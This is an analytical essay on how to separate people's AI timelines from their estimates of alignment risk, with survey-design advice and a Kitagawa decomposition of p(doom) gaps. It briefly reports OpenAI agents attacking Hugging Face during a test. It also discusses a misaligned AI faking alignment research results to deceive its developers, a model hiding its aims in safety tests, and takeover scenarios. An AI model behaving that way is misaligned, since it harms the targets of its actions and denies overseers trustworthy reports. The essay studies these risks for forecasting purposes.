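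The figure for doctors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. The argument is stronger for AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own models to build new ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits on how fast AI can learn. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development because mistakes on the road can kill people. The two think societies won't, and shouldn't, allow companies to rapidly scale up experiments on people and institutions. The AI Futures Project answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so slow development may only reflect how much data current AI needs.

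Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI late, but they say their argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. They also believe that people can keep AI under control without aligning it first. They could therefore stay relaxed even if AGI came early, provided that people remained slow to give it power.

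The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a problem for this view, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before any customer had used them. It shows that development can be dangerous too, though it doesn't show that AI could take over the world from inside a company.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is relaxed for another reason. He doesn't think language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and he has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Byrnes is just as sceptical that language models will reach superintelligence, but he expects a more dangerous method to replace them. Someone who doubts that present methods will lead to AGI can therefore be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on what they expect to come next.

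### Earlier optimists and their reasons

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. All of them seemed to expect AI to progress without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up, which Gleave and Christiano also mentioned.

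They gave other reasons, many of which had little to do with the technical details of AI safety. One was that AI advances through many small improvements, and another was that many technical problems look hopeless but still get solved within about ten years. The second reason is much less reassuring to someone who expects AGI in five years. Fixing problems as they arise could still work on that schedule if the problems were visible and developers took the time to repair them. Shah and Christiano said they might change their views if they learned more about how institutions would handle AI safety.

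They were optimists only compared with people such as Yudkowsky. Shah gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention, and Gleave and Christiano seem to have held roughly similar views. Today someone with a 10% p(doom) might count as an optimist among AI safety leaders but as a pessimist almost anywhere else.

People who expect gradual progress are no longer always optimistic about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research little by little. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden break, but argues that continuous progress can still be too fast for anyone to fix problems as they appear.

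### Someone who fits no cell neatly

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, set out his views in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His timeline is short by the ten-year convention, but longer than the one in *AI 2027*.

He calls himself more optimistic about alignment than the average person who thinks about AI safety. His main argument is that an AI might solve the alignment problem without being smarter than the best human researchers, because companies could run millions of copies of it and get the equivalent of centuries of work. If such an AI comes before any that could defeat humanity, it could solve the problem in time. He also argues that even a misaligned AI would have a motive to do good alignment research, since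 it would want its successor to share its goals. It would then have to do the real work while showing people fake results, and he thinks they would have a plausible chance of catching the deception. Hubinger regards the same motive as a danger.

Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to, given how much effort companies now put into safety. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses most of its potential in some other way, for example through partly misaligned AI, under a dictatorship or after a nuclear war. His p(doom) is therefore 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%). He is optimistic about alignment but still has a high p(doom), because more than half of it comes from this second group of outcomes.

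He also distinguishes the arrival of AGI from the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop a hostile AI. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the gap between them is less than ten years. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Someone who knew only his date for AGI would underestimate how much time he expects people to have for alignment.

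He thinks that time matters a good deal. He estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower if a very good alignment team had years to work and plenty of computing power than if a company rushed a mediocre team.

### When people change their minds

Hinton is probably the best-known person to have changed both beliefs at once. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He also began to warn that such AI might take control. He was worried partly because there was less time, but also because recent language models had led him to suspect that digital minds, whose copies can share whatever each of them learns, might be a better form of intelligence than brains. That suspicion made AGI seem both closer and more dangerous to him.

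His later risk estimates are difficult to read as a trend. MIRI quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes an April 2024 statement in which he put the existential threat above 50%. The first figure covers only 20 years and is what he would tell governments, while the second is his own opinion, so he may not have changed his mind between them.

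Amodei changed his position on slowing AI development during 2026. In a January essay, he favoured limited rules and thought that much stronger action would require better evidence of danger. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. But in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow AI improvement so that efforts to prevent the risks could keep up.

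Two developments had persuaded him, according to The Indian Express. Companies were increasingly using AI to build its successors, which could speed up progress further, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

The first development affects how much time is left, and the second affects how well present methods work, so we can't tell from his case whether a shorter timeline alone would have changed his mind. He also remained conditionally optimistic. In January he already thought the odds were good only if people acted decisively and carefully, and by September he thought acting carefully included slowing down. A survey of p(doom) alone could have missed this change.

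Kokotajlo and Lifland are a cleaner example of changed timelines, but a poor test of whether the two beliefs move together. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI that could do all the programming at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. On the risk curves they had given earlier, these shifts of about a year and a half would have raised Kokotajlo's p(doom) by roughly three percentage points and Lifland's by about one. Nobody can estimate p(doom) that precisely, so even if both reported no change in risk, it wouldn't show that the date had no effect on their views.

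Shlegeris's numbers have the same problem. In 2025 he put the chance of AI takeover at about 35% with no deadline, and in 2026 he again gave about 35%, but for the next ten years. He was probably rounding. Taken literally, the two figures would mean either that he saw almost no chance of a takeover after ten years or that his overall estimate had risen.

Changes in p(doom) can also be too large for timelines to explain. Dalrymple's estimate of extinction risk fell by almost 40 percentage points in January 2026, partly because current models were more aligned than he had expected. Even on Kokotajlo's risk curve, switching from the short timeline to the long one would lower the total risk by only a little over half that much.

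## How can the two beliefs be separated when judging one person's position?

To separate someone's timeline from their view of alignment, we have to ask them how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived on each of several dates, and how likely they think each date is. Once two people have answered both questions, a short calculation shows how much of the difference in their p(doom) comes from their timelines and how much from their estimates of the danger at each date. Public statements rarely contain enough detail for this.

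### Questions to ask

Six questions cover most of what matters:

1. What would count as AGI, and what would count as a catastrophe?
2. By what year do you see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AGI, and how likely is it that AGI never arrives?
3. If AGI arrived in 2030, how likely would it be to cause a catastrophe? What about 2040 and 2060?
4. Suppose AGI will arrive in exactly ten years. How likely are developers to know how to align it by then, with today's level of effort and with ten times as much?
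5. What method do you expect developers to use for the first AGI, and how would your risk estimates change if they used a different one?
6. What could you learn in the next few years that would change your dates but not your risk estimates, or the other way round?

Unclear definitions can change a probability estimate severalfold. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study thought extinction from AI was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader also wasn't sure whether AI "displacing" humans would include people deferring to AI advisers that really served their interests.

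Asking a person for several dates shows how widely their timeline is spread. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked each AI researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fitted a smooth curve to them. Half of the researchers named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For high-level machine intelligence, the researchers who named years saw a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities saw it within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. An interviewer can ask one person in both formats and have them reconcile any conflict between the answers.

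It's also better to ask for dates before describing scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question that asked forecasters which of several scenarios would best match the state of AI in 2030. Its author thought that even the "slow" scenario had well under a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Anyone who agreed would still have had to pick "slow", and so would have seemed to expect progress that they themselves considered rapid.

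The arrival dates in the third question should suit the person answering. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe interviews with 24 people about events that would change their estimates of AI risk. The researchers first asked everyone about 2030, 2050 and 2070, found that these years didn't work well for people with short timelines, and then let participants propose their own. But two people's risk curves can only be compared at dates both were asked about, so a good compromise is to use three standard dates and add one near the person's median.

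McCaslin and colleagues also show how easily interviewers can overlook one of the two beliefs. They wanted participants with every combination of short or long timelines and high or low estimates of risk, but never directly asked about timelines. So they could only report that, judging by the conversations, people who saw more risk generally seemed to have shorter timelines.

The newest forecasting surveys come closer to covering both beliefs. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for AGI timelines (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A few weeks later, it asked the panel about major risks, often under specified scenarios of AI progress, so that it could partly isolate the extra risk from rapid progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Researchers could now match each member's answers across the two surveys, though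 a scenario of rapid progress isn't quite the same as a predicted date for AGI.

Risk curves cover more than alignment, so the fourth question holds time fixed and varies the effort. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a similar design. In that study, 272 experts estimated the harm from each of a range of AI risks over five years, first assuming that organisations and governments continued as they were, and then assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Because the period was the same, the difference between the two estimates shows how much the experts thought the efforts would help.

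Applied to alignment, this can distinguish people who give the same forecast. Suppose two people both give a 30% chance that developers will know how to align AGI in ten years. If ten times as much effort went into alignment, the first would raise that estimate to 80% and the second to 35%. The first thinks the problem is mainly neglect, while the second thinks it is hard.

An interviewer can ask how the risk depends on the way AGI is built by describing the AI instead of giving a date. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how much language models would contribute to a particular danger at about five levels of capability, each represented by a harder benchmark task than the last. Someone could use the same approach to estimate the risk from a language model that can do 90% of jobs, and then the risk from a brain-like AI with the same abilities. Neither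 estimate requires an opinion about when such a system will exist.

### Evidence that would change only one belief

If language models had grown much larger by 2028 but barely improved, most people would expect AGI later. Someone who thinks AGI is equally hard to align however it is built could still keep the same estimate of the risk from AGI built in 2040. If researchers discovered that a widely used model had hidden its aims in every safety test, the same person might raise that estimate a lot without changing when they expect AGI. A person who can't think of any evidence that would affect one belief but not the other may be treating them as a single belief, perhaps because both follow from one picture of AGI or from general pessimism.

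People often find it easier to react to a hypothetical result than to say what would change their minds. In a pilot survey by METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would be affected if certain evaluations produced particular results. An interviewer could read out such a result and ask for both a new timeline and a new risk estimate for 2040.

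McCaslin and colleagues judge which questions are worth asking by how much the answer would change a person's risk estimate on average, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%. One event has an even chance of happening. It would raise the estimate to 25% if it happened and lower it to 15% if it didn't, a change of five points either way. Another event would raise the estimate to 80% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so learning whether it happened would change the estimate by about 1.2 points on average.

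The estimates also have to fit together. If someone at 20% says they would go up to 40% after an event that has a 30% chance of happening, they must go down to about 11% if it doesn't happen. If they say they would stay at 20% in that case, they don't really believe at least one of the numbers they gave.

Eight superforecasters rated questions from McCaslin and colleagues' interviews alongside popular ones from forecasting sites. On average, learning whether AI had caused large-scale deaths by 2050 and met an ineffectual response would have resolved about 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction by 2100, compared with only 0.14% for learning whether machines had reached parity with human intelligence. Learning that AGI had arrived would apparently have done little to change how dangerous they thought it was. The experts tended to be more interested in advanced capabilities and whether anyone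 had succeeded in aligning AI, though McCaslin and colleagues consider this comparison weak because so few people took part.

These ratings cover only changes in risk. To separate the two beliefs, forecasters would also need to say how each event would change their predicted date for AGI.

### Splitting the gap between two people

Suppose A and B have answered the questions about dates and risk, and both are certain that AGI will arrive eventually:

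| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI after 2030 | 40% | 90% |
| Risk if AGI arrives by 2030 | 30% | 70% |
| Risk if AGI arrives after 2030 | 20% | 60% |
| Total risk | 26% | 61% |

B's total is 35 points higher than A's. If B kept the same risk curve but had A's timeline, B's total would rise from 61% to 66%. If A had B's timeline, A's total would fall from 26% to 21%. So the different risk curves add 40 points to the gap, and the different timelines subtract 5. Both A and B think a late arrival is safer, and B would be slightly more worried with a shorter timeline. Someone who saw only the totals and the timelines might wrongly conclude that B is more worried because B expects AGI later.

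Demographers use the same calculation to compare death rates. A town with many retired people can have a higher death rate than a younger town even if its residents are healthier at every age. In 1955, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting such a difference into one part that comes from the residents' ages and another that comes from the death rates at each age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, give her formula. For our purposes, the periods in which AGI might arrive replace the age groups, and the risk in each period replaces the death rate:

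Timeline part = the sum, over all periods, of (average of the two risks) × (B's probability − A's probability)

Risk part = the sum, over all periods, of (average of the two probabilities) × (B's risk − A's risk)

For A and B, the timeline part is 50 × (0.1 − 0.6) + 40 × (0.9 − 0.4) = −25 + 20 = −5 points. The risk part is 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 40 = 14 + 26 = 40 points. The two parts always add up to the whole gap.

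Kitagawa's formula uses averages because the result can otherwise depend on which belief we change first. The order doesn't matter for A and B, since both risk curves fall by ten points. But suppose B put the risk after 2030 at 40% instead of 60%, which would make B's total 43%. If we started from A's 26% and changed the timeline first, we would attribute −5 points to timelines and 22 to risk. If we changed the risk curve first, we would attribute −15 points to timelines and 32 to risk. The formula gives the average of the two results, which is −10 points for timelines and 27 for risk. Kitagawa also developed a version without averages, which reports the part that depends on both differences as a third component.

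Some researchers call the method a Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska find the name misleading, because the method that Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced in 1973 uses regression and covers many more cases, with Kitagawa's method as a special case. Kitagawa's version needs only the proportions and rates, so we can apply it to any two people who have published a timeline and a risk curve for the same periods.

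Using only two periods can give a wrong answer. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 25% if AGI arrives in the 2030s and 10% if it arrives after 2060, but if AGI has not arrived by 2030, one expects it in the 2030s and the other after 2060. Asked for the risk "after 2030", the first would answer 25% and the second 10%. The formula would count this difference as disagreement about danger, although they disagree only about dates. Shorter periods reduce this error.

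The formula also can't explain why two risk curves differ. B might think alignment is harder than A does, trust AI companies less, or worry more about dictators using AI that obeys them. The questions about effort and method are meant to identify the reason.

### Reading a single published number

If the head of a company says only that their p(doom) is 10%, we first need to know what "doom" includes, whether the estimate has a deadline, whether it is conditional on AGI arriving, and whether it is the speaker's own opinion or a forecast of what others will say.

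Even if a speaker clearly means a 10% chance of catastrophe from AGI by 2100, we can infer only that the chance of AGI by then and the average risk if it arrives are each at least 10%, because their product is 10%.

A high number is more informative. Someone who says 90% must think that AGI has at least a 90% chance of arriving by the deadline and, if it does, at least a 90% chance on average of causing a catastrophe. Someone who says 1% could have almost any timeline, or almost any view of how dangerous AGI would be, as long as they don't think it is both likely to arrive by the deadline and likely to end in catastrophe.

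Adding a median date for AGI helps considerably. If the speaker with a p(doom) of 10% by 2100 gives a median date of 2035, their chance of AGI by 2100 must be between 50% and 100%, so the average risk if AGI arrives by then must be between 10% and 20%. This still doesn't show whether the speaker thinks delay would help, because the average could combine a high risk for early AGI with a low risk for late AGI, or the reverse.

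Sometimes a speaker gives enough figures to calculate how their estimate of the risk depends on when AGI arrives. If someone puts their total p(doom) at 20%, the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50%, and the risk in that case at 30%, their estimate for all other cases must be 10%. That 10% covers both AGI arriving after 2035 and AGI never arriving, so it may understate how dangerous they think late AGI would be.

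We also can't tell from a single number how much evidence the speaker has. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) compares the problem to a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star as one in three, but someone who heard only that estimate couldn't tell that you hadn't seen the other three sides.

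Lohn points out that a p(doom) of 25% can represent very different states of knowledge. One person might be 25% certain that there will be a catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't. Another might be 0.1% certain that there will be one, 0.3% certain that there won't, and otherwise ignorant. The ratio is one to three in both cases, but the second person should presumably change their estimate much more readily when new evidence appears. Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. Asking the same two questions about AGI's arrival would show which of a person's two beliefs is closer to a guess.

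Many people have probably borrowed their estimate of either AI timelines or risk from someone else. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few experts have both deep knowledge of a particular danger and enough understanding of AI development. A security specialist might have studied AI accidents for years but repeat a colleague's date for AGI. If that specialist expects a short timeline and a high risk, this isn't evidence that they see a connection between the two.

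### How wording changes the estimates

People can give very different estimates of the same risk when the question's format changes. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they first showed respondents examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might protect them from this effect to some extent, but nobody has shown how much.

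The two surveys differed in both the format and the examples, so we don't know which had the larger effect. The lower answer also isn't necessarily closer to what people really think, since a list of rare events might push estimates down and a percentage scale might push them up.

Smaller changes in wording matter among AI researchers as well. In 2023, their median estimate was 5% for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10% for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would do so. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so nobody could consistently give it the higher probability. Different researchers answered the two questions, so none of them had to reconcile the two estimates.

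The safest comparisons are between answers that one person gave in the same format. If asking for odds instead of percentages divided someone's risk estimates by ten, 30% for early AGI and 20% for late AGI would become 3% and 2%, which is still a fall of a third. But if A had answered in odds and B in percentages, the format might account for most of the 35-point gap between them. Asking one person in both formats is a useful check. Someone who says 2% and then 1 in 10,000 doesn't yet have a settled estimate, so a small difference between their risk estimates for 2030 and 2040 shouldn't be given much weight.

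Repeating the interview some months later would also help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning the same experts repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

### What an arrival date reveals about the AI

Even a risk estimate for a fixed date mixes the effect of having more time with what the date reveals about the AI. Consider someone who expects early AGI to be a language model and is less sure about late AGI:

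| | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is a language model | 90% | 30% |
| Risk if it is a language model | 20% | 10% |
| Risk if it uses a new method | 60% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 24% | 38% |

This person thinks that fifteen more years would make either kind of AI safer, but if asked only for the overall risk on each date, they would seem to think that delay makes AGI more dangerous. Kitagawa's formula, with the kinds of AI in place of the arrival periods, can separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the shift towards a new method within one person's answers. The extra time lowers the risk by 10 points and the shift raises it by 24, for a net increase of 14.

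An interviewer can't specify everything else that a date might suggest, because each added condition makes the scenario harder to imagine. Many of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees hesitated even over a single probability of extinction by 2100, although most had thought about the subject a lot. It's probably best to specify the method and the reason for the date, then ask what else the person was picturing when they answered.
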